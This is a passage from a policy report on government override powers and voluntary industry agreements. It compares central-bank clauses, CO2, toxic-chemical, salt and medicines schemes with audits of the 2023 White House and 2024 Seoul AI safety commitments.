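An override for AI would be harder still to judge, because people outside a developer see few of its decisions. They might learn that a developer had delayed a release, but not whether the reason was the override, a failed test or a shortage of chips. Requiring developers to publish any formal warning from a minister, and their reply, would at least give researchers some evidence.

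### How the US government has acted against AI developers

The US government has intervened against an AI developer without needing an override clause. In June 2026 it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market. It then worked with the company to strengthen the models' security before they became available again, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed* (Forlini, 2026).

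This intervention was powerful and quick, but it was a poor override when judged by the features of the central-bank clauses. If an agreed objective had named a security standard, Anthropic would have known in advance what the models had to meet, and everyone else would have known what the government was enforcing. American export-control law allows officials to impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without a vote in Congress or an end date. Export controls are also an awkward basis for deciding whether a model is safe enough for customers at home, because they exist to keep technology from foreign buyers.

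The controls also applied to only one company's models. New Zealand's 2021 Act generally forbids ministers from directing the Bank to bring about a result for a particular person, which prevents them from using the Bank to reward friends or punish enemies. The US government may have had good reason to single out Anthropic if its models were the most dangerous at the time. But a rule that covered every model above a stated capability threshold would have made that reason easier to check.

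The intervention may have influenced other developers. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and that Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to one of its models. Both companies may have feared similar treatment. But the president had already asked developers for early access in his June executive order, and both may have planned to cooperate anyway.

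A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 went differently because the government wanted fewer restrictions. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

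The dispute did well on publicity, since both sides argued their case openly. But the government, unlike Canada's finance minister, could not issue a specific instruction that the other party had to follow. It could only stop buying from Anthropic and make it harder for others to do so. Anthropic kept its restrictions and the government lost a supplier, at least for a time.

Many people who want governments to be able to tighten safety objectives would be uneasy about letting them loosen a developer's limits on surveillance. An agreement therefore has to specify which commitments an override covers. The override could apply to the agreed objectives but not to any stricter limits the developer has set for itself.

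Secrecy is sometimes justified in such cases. If a model can break into widely used software, publishing the full reason for an override could help attackers before anyone has repaired the flaw. New Zealand's 2021 Act deals sensibly with a similar problem. The minister may delay publishing an order to trade currency if publicity would make it less effective, but must reconsider the delay at least once every 12 months. For AI, a much shorter interval would be better, and the government could announce the override immediately and publish the technical details later.

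### Ordinary legislation

The strongest way for a legislature to override an agreement is to pass an ordinary law. The agreement does not need a clause allowing this. A law can impose penalties, binds developers that never signed the agreement, and does not expire unless the legislature decides it should. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A more lenient agreement with the White House does not exempt a developer from these duties.

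Illinois has pursued its own measure, SB 315. State legislatures were not parties to the White House Accord, and a voluntary agreement with the president does not override state law. Only Congress, or federal rules with the force of law, could override it. A developer that wants one set of objectives for the whole country therefore has a reason to seek a federal statute, even a fairly strict one.

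Legislation is slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and developers then had another year to prepare. Those steps add up to about 18 months, longer than the leading AI model usually stays ahead. A legislature may also fail to act at all, as Canada's did in 1961 when its two chambers disagreed. An agreement therefore needs a faster override for emergencies, even if everyone accepts that the legislature has final authority.

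### Ministers or legislators

A legislature has a better democratic claim than a minister to replace an agreed objective, mainly because the minister is already a party to the agreement. A minister who overrides the objective is releasing one side from a bargain, either because circumstances have changed or because the bargain has become inconvenient. Legislators who did not negotiate the text can better judge which reason applies, and they include the opposition, which has a strong incentive to ask awkward questions.

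The Australian witnesses disagreed about this. Matt Grudnoff, an economist at the Australia Institute, argued that an elected government should prevail over an unelected board because the government is ultimately responsible to the people. De Brouwer objected that section 11 was mainly an executive power and so raised concerns about parliamentary sovereignty. Peter Costello, a former treasurer, also thought parliamentary sovereignty was the central question, but he wanted to keep the clause.

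The distinction matters less where the cabinet controls a majority in parliament, as it did in New Zealand in the 1950s. Unelected second chambers also complicate it. Canada's Senate blocked the bill against Coyne, and Britain's House of Lords could end a Treasury order by refusing to approve it. People may see such powers as a safeguard or as undemocratic, depending on their view of the government of the day.

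In the United States, voters elect the president and Congress separately, so the choice matters more. The Constitution also prevents the country from copying New Zealand's rule that its House may disallow an order. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress could not cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto. A version of Britain's rule could work, because a president's order would lapse unless Congress passed a law to continue it.

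In an emergency, ministers can act within hours and can see intelligence that most legislators cannot. This supports letting them suspend an objective briefly and requiring a legislative vote to keep the suspension in force. However, the risk depends on whether they tighten or loosen the objective. If a minister wrongly tightens it for 28 days, a developer loses a month of sales, but if a minister wrongly loosens it and the developer makes a dangerous model freely downloadable, a later vote cannot reverse the release.

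## What happened when governments agreed targets with private industries

Central banks are not run for profit, so their history is a poor guide to how a company behaves once it has signed an objective. Governments have also agreed targets with carmakers, chemical companies, food manufacturers and drug companies. American companies met a target for toxic chemicals a year early, perhaps mostly with cuts they would have made anyway. English food companies fell well short of a target for salt, but they probably cut more than they would have without it. Whether companies met a target is therefore weak evidence of whether the agreement worked.

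### Carmakers and carbon dioxide

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. The average in 1995 was 185 grams, according to Just Auto's *Belgium*, so the carmakers had to cut it by about a quarter. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made the same promise for 2009. Because competitors who agree on joint targets may break competition law, the Commission had to clear the agreement before it could start, as CORDIS's *ACEA commitment in compliance with competition rules* describes.

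The monitoring was fairly well designed. Governments supplied data on newly registered cars, and the Commission and ACEA reviewed progress together, according to DieselNet's *EU*. When the laboratory test changed after the carmakers had signed, the Commission lowered later results by 0.7% to keep them comparable. But *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*, from the campaign group Transport & Environment, says official results regularly came out late. The Commission threatened to propose a law if the carmakers fell short.

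European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach to reduce CO2* (2010) gives these averages for ACEA's members:

| Year | Grams per kilometre | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 169.2 | |
| 2001 | 167.0 | −2.2 |
| 2002 | 164.4 | −2.6 |
| 2003 | 162.5 | −1.9 |
| 2004 | 160.7 | −1.8 |
| 2005 | 160.0 | −0.7 |
| 2006 | 159.7 | −0.3 |
| 2007 | 157.0 | −2.7 |
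| 2008 | 152.3 | −4.7 |
| 2009 | 145.1 | −7.2 |

ACEA made about 73% of the promised cut and missed its target by 12.3 grams. The Japanese and Korean manufacturers came much closer, reaching 142.6 and 141.8 grams in 2009.

An easy interim target concealed the carmakers' slow progress for a while. ACEA's members were supposed to reach 165 to 170 grams by 2003, and they beat that range with 162.5. But steady progress from 185 to 140 grams would have brought them to about 157 by then, so they were about 5 grams behind while officially on course. Over the next three years they nearly stopped improving.

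The Commission's reports do not estimate what carmakers would have sold without the agreement. Emissions per car might have fallen anyway, because fuel was expensive and many buyers were switching to diesel cars, which use less fuel. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) has enough data for a rough estimate of the effect of diesel. Diesel's share of new cars rose from 31% in 2000 to 51% in 2008, while average emissions across all manufacturers fell by about 19 grams of CO2 per kilometre. If diesel's share had stayed at 31%, new cars in 2008 would have averaged about 155 grams instead of 153.5. The same calculation using emissions figures for new cars in 2000 gives a difference of about 3 grams, so the switch to diesel seems to explain only 1 to 3 grams of the fall.

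That sum understates the importance of diesel, because diesel cars were mostly larger ones. In 2008 the average new diesel car weighed 1,508 kg and the average new petrol car 1,228 kg. DieselNet considers the agreement an important reason for the switch to diesel. If so, the carmakers met part of their promise with engines that emit more nitrogen oxides than petrol engines do. Nitrogen oxides harm the lungs, and the agreement did not cover them.

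In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would replace the voluntary target with a law. ACEA's average had fallen by 1.6 grams a year between 2000 and 2006, and it fell by 4.9 grams a year over the next three years. This is roughly what the theory of legislative threats predicts, since a law that had been a distant possibility was now likely. But the financial crisis also led people to buy smaller cars, several governments paid drivers to scrap old cars, and France began taxing high-emission cars in January 2008. The Commission thinks carmakers may have started preparing for the law by 2009, but nobody can tell from these averages how much of the fall is due to those preparations.

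The European Union (2009) adopted a regulation that set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015. It also fixed a weakness in the agreement, which had set a target for the association's average but none for individual companies. The regulation gave each manufacturer its own limit and a penalty per car for exceeding it: €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. At those rates, a miss of 12.3 grams would cost about €930 per car. ACEA's members sold 11.5 million cars in 2008, so they would have owed about €10.7 billion, compared with nothing under the agreement.

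New cars in the EU averaged less than 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2013, two years before the final deadline, but some of this improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between official and on-road emissions grew from about 10% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015. The binding penalty gave carmakers a stronger reason to do well on the test as well as to cut emissions.

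### Toxic chemicals in the United States

In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Unlike the Commission, the EPA wrote the terms itself, and companies decided whether to sign up. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* calls this type of scheme a public voluntary programme.

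The EPA made no explicit threat. Innes and Sam (2008) quote its assurance that participation was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would not be inspected less for joining or more for refusing. Bad publicity was probably a stronger motive. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes how companies named prominently in an advertisement about polluters went straight to the EPA and promised to do better.

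The companies reached the 50% goal in 1994, but the EPA had measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme existed. A company that released 100 tonnes in 1988, 80 tonnes in 1991 and 50 tonnes in 1995 would have met the goal, although it made two-fifths of the cut before the programme began. American food manufacturers later benefited from an early baseline too. According to *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments*, 16 companies began a joint initiative in October 2009 and promised to sell a trillion fewer calories by 2012 than they had in 2007.

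Other laws also lowered the figures. Two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer, and the United States was already phasing them out under an international treaty. A research project funded by the National Science Foundation tried to separate the programme's effect from the effects of such phase-outs and of changes in what companies had to report.

Comparing companies that joined with companies that didn't can address these problems, since both groups faced the same treaty and the same economy. But the comparison is open to selection bias, because companies choose whether to join, and those that do may differ in ways that affect their pollution.

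Take ten companies with equal emissions. Five have already ordered cleaner equipment that will cut their releases by 40%, and five have no such plans and will cut theirs by 10%. When the government offers a voluntary programme, the first five sign, because they get good publicity for something they were about to do. Participants then cut releases by 40% and the others by 10%. The programme seems to be worth 30 percentage points, but it has done nothing. In general,

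measured difference = effect of the programme + difference that would have existed anyway

The second term can also be negative. If mostly old, dirty plants joined because they had the worst reputations, and those plants were hard to clean up, a programme that worked could appear to have had no effect.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, tried to remove this bias for companies in the US chemical industry. They estimated what led companies to join, and found that public recognition and the hope of avoiding liability and regulatory costs were strong incentives. After allowing for this, they found that participants still cut their releases by more than non-participants did, though by less than the programme's goals.

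Later work was less encouraging. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at companies from 19 industry groups that the EPA had invited in 1991. They concluded that the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters, but that the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995 came from an independent trend. For example, a company whose releases fell by 10% a year both before and after it joined would look much cleaner by the end, but joining would not have changed the rate of decline.

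Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, found that participants cut releases significantly faster. The effect was weaker when Bi and Khanna recorded participation by company instead of by plant. One likely reason is that a company could join without involving all its plants. For example, if participating plants cut releases by 40% and all other plants by 20%, the difference is 20 points. A company with half its plants in the programme would average 30%, and the difference would shrink to 10 points.

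Researchers still disagree about the 33/50 programme after two decades, even though it had unusually good data. US law requires large plants to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they join a voluntary programme. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used these reports rather than voluntary ones because Kim and Lyon had found that companies' voluntary claims about greenhouse gas cuts might be no more than greenwash. Without compulsory reporting by companies outside the programme, researchers would have had nobody to compare the participants with.

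Comparing participants with non-participants can also miss part of an agreement's effect. If companies expect a law covering all of them unless the whole industry improves, those that refuse to sign may improve too. The two groups would then look alike, and the agreement would seem to have failed even though the threat of a law had led both to improve. This matters little for 33/50, which had no explicit threat of legislation, but it would matter for a safety agreement that a government backed with a draft bill.

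### Salt in English food

England ran two voluntary schemes for salt, one after the other. The same companies sold food to the same population under both, so comparing the schemes is more useful for studying the design of agreements than most comparisons are.

In 2003 the Food Standards Agency (FSA), a government body that works at arm's length from ministers, set out to reduce average salt intake from 9.5 to 6 grams a day by 2010. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* describes how the agency consulted food companies and then, in 2006, published targets for 85 types of food. The targets were voluntary, but ministers repeatedly threatened to make them compulsory if companies did badly. The FSA kept a databank of the salt in products and commissioned surveys in which people collected their urine for 24 hours. These samples show how much salt people have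 eaten without relying on their memory or on food companies.

In 2011 a new government brought in the Public Health Responsibility Deal, under which companies and other organisations chose pledges from a list. The deal kept the FSA's existing salt targets for 2012, but companies set the later ones. Each partner reported on its own progress every year, and was asked for figures on some pledges but only a written account on others.

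In 2019, Laverty and colleagues compared the two periods using an interrupted time series, estimating the yearly trends before and after the change and testing whether they differed. Under the FSA, men's daily salt intake fell by 0.20 grams a year and women's by 0.12. Between 2011 and 2014, the yearly falls shrank to 0.11 and 0.07 grams. Laverty's team used a model of how salt affects blood pressure and disease to estimate that the slowdown led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease by 2018.

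The comparison avoids selection bias because the surveys covered the whole population, not only the customers of companies that signed. But the main analysis used only five surveys, and just two of them, from 2011 and 2014, fell in the Responsibility Deal period. For men, the slower trend adds up to a difference of about 0.27 grams by 2014. The margin of error on a single survey could be larger than that. For example, the estimate for men in 2000/01 was 10.5 grams, with a 95% range from 10.1 to 11.0.

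The estimate also assumes that salt intake would have kept falling at the old rate. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake*, Alun Hughes, a professor of cardiovascular physiology, called this plausible but impossible to verify. Tom Sanders, a nutrition scientist, pointed out that many people find unsalted food unpalatable. If companies had made the easy cuts first, progress would have slowed under any scheme. When Laverty and colleagues assumed instead that the decline would gradually level off, the estimate dropped to 6,100 extra cases.

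Later figures are consistent with a real slowdown in salt reduction, though they do not settle when it began. Queen Mary University of London's *Increased salt intake in England from 2014-18* reports that intake fell from 9.38 grams in 2003 to 7.58 in 2014, then rose to 8.39 by 2018. But Tan, in *Latest survey reveals that our salt intake has not come down*, interprets the national survey as showing no decline for ten years. If so, progress ended before the Responsibility Deal started.

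The evidence on what companies did under the Deal is stronger. In *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) brought together several years of interviews, case studies and analyses of pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work, and asked how many of the reported actions the Deal had probably prompted.

| Area | Share of actions that the Deal may have prompted |
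|---|---|
| Food | 26% |
| Physical activity | 15% |
| Alcohol | 11% |
| Health at work | 7% |

Most of the remaining actions appeared to be under way already. One business informant told the researchers that "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway". The percentages are imprecise because they are judgements based partly on companies' own patchy reports, but they match the interviews and the behaviour of the five companies that had already ordered cleaner equipment.

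Knai and colleagues trace the problem to the people who wrote the pledges. Senior industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats in the group that oversaw the Deal and 11 of the 15 in the group responsible for alcohol. They preferred to give customers information, which has little effect on drinking or diet, and avoided price rises and limits on marketing, which work better but reduce companies' sales. Six health organisations, including the British Medical Association, withdrew before the launch, which left industry with even more influence over the pledges.

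Some of the pledges were precise. According to *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England*, alcohol companies promised that by December 2013 more than 80% of products on shelves would carry labels with unit content, health guidelines and a warning about drinking in pregnancy. Anyone could check this by visiting shops, but companies could meet the pledge without reducing drinking. An AI safety agreement could have the same flaw if it counted published test reports and ignored how the models behaved.

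Companies that stayed out of the Deal faced no penalty, and some that joined worried that competitors would benefit without contributing. A few food companies told journalists that they would prefer regulation because it would bind everyone. The FSA's scheme was also voluntary, but its targets covered whole categories of food, and a law would have applied to every company selling those foods.

Average salt intake was still well above the FSA's goal of 6 grams in 2010. Even so, the scheme has a better claim to have worked than 33/50 does, because its goal was far enough from existing practice for companies to miss it. British governments have kept setting voluntary salt targets, and the current scheme has 108 of them (Bandy, Amies-Cull and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the Potential Impact of the 2024 UK Salt Reduction Targets*).

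### The price of medicines in Britain

Britain's medicines scheme resembles an agreed objective more closely than the other three do. The Department of Health and Social Care, NHS England and the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) negotiate it about every five years. The current version runs from January 2024 to December 2028. Companies that don't join must pay a levy on their sales under a statutory scheme. *VPAG 2024*, from the Department of Health and Social Care, collects the full agreement, the annual payment rates and the decisions of a panel that settles disputes.

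The scheme limits total spending but lets each company set its own prices. The House of Commons Library explains that the agreement sets a baseline for NHS spending on branded medicines and caps how fast that spending may grow. If spending exceeds the cap, companies repay a percentage of their sales.

In a simplified version, spending starts at £10 billion and may grow by 4%, to £10.4 billion. If the NHS spends £12 billion, companies have to return the extra £1.6 billion, so each repays 13.3% of its sales. If it spends £13 billion, the rate is 20%. The payment rises with the size of the miss, as in Walsh's contract for central bankers, and nobody has to prove that a company did anything wrong.

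A shared cap still allows free-riding. If a company with sales of £600 million sells another £100 million, total repayments rise by £100 million, but the company pays only about £18 million of the increase and its competitors pay the rest. A joint safety objective for six developers would have the same weakness if one careless developer could spread the consequences over the other five.

The headline rate applies only to newer medicines, generally those in their first 12 years on the market. For older ones, companies pay between 10% and 35%, depending on the discounts they already give, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Medicines rebate rate to fall by more than one-third in 2026* (2025).

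In 2025 the headline payment rate reached a record, which the government puts at 22.9% and the ABPI at 22.5%. Companies complained that such payments were unsustainable and discouraged investment in Britain, Smout reported. Talks about changing the scheme failed (The Pharma Letter, *UK VPAG payment rate for newer medicines will be 14.5% in 2026*). By November the government had extended the deadline for companies' 2026 decisions three times (ABPI, *VPAG payment rate for newer medicines will be 14.5% in 2026*, 2025).

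A trade deal with the United States ended the deadlock in December 2025. Britain promised to keep the rebate rate for newer medicines at or below 15% for three years, and to raise by 25% the price threshold at which the NHS will pay for a new drug. In return, the United States would remove tariffs on British medicines. The higher threshold will cost about £1 billion a year by 2029, according to Newswav's *Drug rebate rate cut by over a third after zero tariff deal*.

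On 10 December 2025 the Department of Health and Social Care (2025) announced a rate of 14.5% for 2026. According to minutes the department published, the rate fell mainly because patents had expired on some medicines, which moved them from the newer group to the older one. The new ceiling did not cause the drop, but it will matter if spending rises again, because the NHS would then bear a cost that companies used to repay.

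The deal also changed the fallback for companies outside the voluntary scheme. In June 2026 the government cut the statutory levy from 24.3% to 16.5% to give it "broad commercial equivalence" with the voluntary scheme, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Branded medicines levy cut under statutory scheme* (2026). At the headline rates, a company with £1 billion in sales of newer medicines would have saved £98 million a year by staying in the voluntary scheme before the cut, but only £20 million after it. These figures ignore differences in what each scheme covers, but drug companies now have less to lose by refusing the next agreement, which weakens the government's position in the negotiations for 2029.

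The agreement was supposed to last until the end of 2028, but after two years, pressure from a government that had not signed it led to changes. A safety agreement between a European government and American AI developers would be vulnerable to the same kind of pressure, whatever its renegotiation terms.

The scheme clearly makes companies repay money, because the formula turns any excess into a repayment. Its wider effects are much less certain. Without the agreement, companies would have paid the statutory levy, so a fair test would compare the two schemes, but most companies joined the voluntary one, leaving few outsiders to compare them with. The industry's claim that high payments drove away investment is also hard to check, since companies have many reasons for announcing such decisions and benefit if ministers believe the payments were the cause.

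### What separated the agreements that worked

Broader research is fairly discouraging. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) reviewed voluntary environmental agreements in 2003 and found that companies had met most of the targets, but that few of the agreements had improved the environment significantly more than would have happened anyway. Morgenstern and Pizer reached a similar view in *Reality Check* (2007), a collection of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. A summary in *Resources* (2007) concludes that "truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements is lacking" and that voluntary programmes are hard to justify when a government wants major changes in behaviour.

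Darnall and Sides combined nine earlier studies of American programmes and found disappointing results, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Weak goals partly explain these results. Darnall suggested that some companies weren't keeping to the goals, and that companies outside a programme sometimes had stronger ones.

The salt targets and the Responsibility Deal count separately below, because they differed so much in design.

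| Agreement | Baseline | Data | Fallback | Free riders | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers, 1998 | Average for 1995 | Official registrations and a laboratory test | A law, likely only from 2007 | No company had its own target | Unclear; emissions fell faster once a law was likely |
| 33/50, 1991 | 1988, three years too early | Company reports required by law | None stated | Few companies joined, but they produced much of the pollution | Disputed |
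| Salt targets, 2003 | Urine survey | Government surveys and product databank | Repeated threats of a law | Targets covered whole food categories | Probably a faster decline |
| Responsibility Deal, 2011 | None for the Deal as a whole | Mostly companies' own reports | Weak | No penalty for staying out | Little |
| Medicines, 2024 | Agreed level of spending | Sales data and published rates | Statutory levy | Outsiders pay the levy | Companies repay the excess; wider effects unknown |

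The evidence that companies changed what they did is strongest for the salt targets and the medicines scheme. Both had four advantages to some degree: a baseline, data that companies could not easily shape, a law in reserve and few ways to benefit from staying out. The Responsibility Deal had almost none of these. But five cases are too few to show which advantage matters most, particularly when governments tend to provide them together. When England switched schemes in 2011, for example, it changed who set the targets, who checked them and how credible the threat was at about the same time.

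The carmakers' agreement suggests that good data is not enough to make a government act promptly. Officials published a reliable figure for average emissions each year, so everyone could see progress stall after 2004. Yet an anonymous Commission official told Just Auto that it was "politically incorrect" to predict that the carmakers would miss the target, and the Commission waited until 2007 to announce a law. If the agreement had required the Commission to propose a law as soon as emissions were 5 grams above a straight line to the target, the carmakers would have faced that law about three years earlier.

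A baseline is the easiest of the four to provide, but a government can only collect it before the agreement starts to change what companies do. For AI agents that leave their authorised scope, that would mean testing every major developer's models in the same way, including those of companies that do not intend to sign, and recording the results before negotiations begin. Otherwise, developers that expected a target might count improvements they had already made, as the 33/50 companies did by accident.

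## The AI commitments of 2023 and 2024, and audits of whether they were kept

By the end of 2024, sixteen companies had made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House about the safety of their AI models. No statute required these public promises, and they carried no penalty of their own. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 parts and looked for public evidence that each company had done each part. They found it 53% of the time. The companies may also have done some of the remaining 47% without leaving public evidence, because most of the commitments did not oblige them to publish anything.

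### The White House text

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the commitments listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and the White House announced in July 2024 that Apple had joined too.

| Topic | What the companies promised | Average score from Wang and colleagues |
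|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts attack major new models to find dangers | 35% |
| Information | Work towards sharing news of risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Model weights | Restrict access, guard against theft by insiders and store the weights securely | 23% |
| Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find weaknesses | 34% |
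| AI-generated sound and images | Develop watermarks or other marks of origin | 92% |
| Public reports | Publish new models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| Risks to society | Support research on bias and privacy, and protect children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

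The text had no deadlines and no measures of success. Companies had to red-team major new models, for example, but the text did not specify how long the testing should last or what result would make a model unfit to release. The promise to mark AI-generated images covered only systems that a company introduced after it had developed its marking method, and there was no deadline for developing one.

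The scope was also odd, because commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that released a model as capable as GPT-4 had therefore not committed to test it or report on it. When the second group of companies joined, the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own best model.

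The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. But the text did not specify whose regulations would count, and nobody had the job or the authority to decide when that had happened. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. It overlaps with the commitment on public reports but not with the one on watermarks, so a developer could argue that some of its promises had lapsed.

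The Biden administration presented the commitments as a first step towards legally binding obligations, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". In January 2025 a new administration revoked the federal AI safety requirements that had followed, but left the companies' promises in place. In Segerson and Miceli's model, companies do less when a law becomes less likely. The audit could not test whether this happened after the revocation, because it only covered evidence up to 31 December 2024.

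The only possible sanction was action by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices and has sometimes treated a broken public promise as one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Precise promises would be easier to enforce, because the FTC could show that a company had missed a date for restricting access to its model weights but would struggle to show that it had failed to protect children in general.

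### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues took the wording of each of their 30 yes-or-no indicators from the commitments. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the others. They accepted only material that the companies had published themselves, so leaks and press reports did not count.

OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple satisfied four, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories scored much higher than the eight that joined in September. Wang's team suspects that the first group's business practices were already closer to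 the commitments, which would be another case of selection bias.

The weakest area was the security of model weights. The average score is 17% in the paper's abstract, which gives Palantir no marks, and 23% in its results, which give it full marks. At least ten companies scored zero either way. Low scores may reflect secrecy rather than poor security, since companies have good reason not to tell potential thieves how they guard their weights. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each measure they looked for had been disclosed by at least one company. The others could probably say more without much danger.

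Watermarking has the highest score, but that score is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and got their points without doing anything. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%. The simple average of the other seven commitments is about 43%.

The scoring was also generous where the promises were vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. All sixteen companies got a point for joining a forum on safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that let the institute examine their models.

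A high score is weak evidence that a promise changed what a company did. In the automated part of their search, Wang and colleagues looked for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first commitments. A company that hired outside testers that March could get a point for it, even though it had not yet promised to do so. The 33/50 programme for toxic chemicals similarly gave companies credit for cuts they had made before it began.

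Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after signing, what they have done for each commitment, partly to show whether they changed their behavior. These reports would help, but it is hard to check a company's account of what it would have done without signing. Scores from outside researchers would be better if they were taken before the companies signed and included some companies that never did. It is too late to collect a full set of these scores for the 2023 commitments because companies often remove old documents from their websites.

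### Thresholds and a deadline in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Nine of the sixteen signatories had already signed the White House text. The others were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, so the group now included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

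*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in full in the AGORA policy database, improved on the White House list by adding a deadline and risk thresholds. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Each also had to define the threshold at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless safeguards reduced it, explain how it had chosen that threshold, and make it possible to assess whether a model had passed it. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

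However, the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", so a company could choose a level of danger that none of its models would reach for years. The text also allowed companies to change their approach to any of its eight paragraphs, as long as they published their reasons. It therefore seems that a company could revise even the document's firmest commitment, the promise not to develop or deploy, by explaining the change in a blog post.

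Governments already had some reason for caution. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four developers had agreed to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet given that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework in November 2025, nine months after the deadline. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, lists the twelve companies that had published one. Ten of the twelve were original signatories. The six original signatories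 not on the list were IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

This result is much clearer than most of the White House scores, because the companies had promised to publish a particular document by a particular date. Researchers could see that a company had missed the deadline without knowing anything about its internal practices. There was no penalty for missing the deadline, and eight companies missed it even though compliance was easy to check.

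### What the twelve policies had in common

METR compared the published policies in December 2025 and counted how many included each of nine elements:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards when a model is deployed | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows the policy | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
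| Timing of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Only six of the twenty signatories had written down conditions for halting both development and deployment, as they had promised in Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's published policy had conditions for neither. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, but this did not necessarily breach the promise, because the Seoul text allowed companies to base thresholds on other things, such as estimates of risk.

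Even policies with thresholds used different comparisons. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compared a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considered the extra harm compared with a world without generative AI. Meta's thresholds depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

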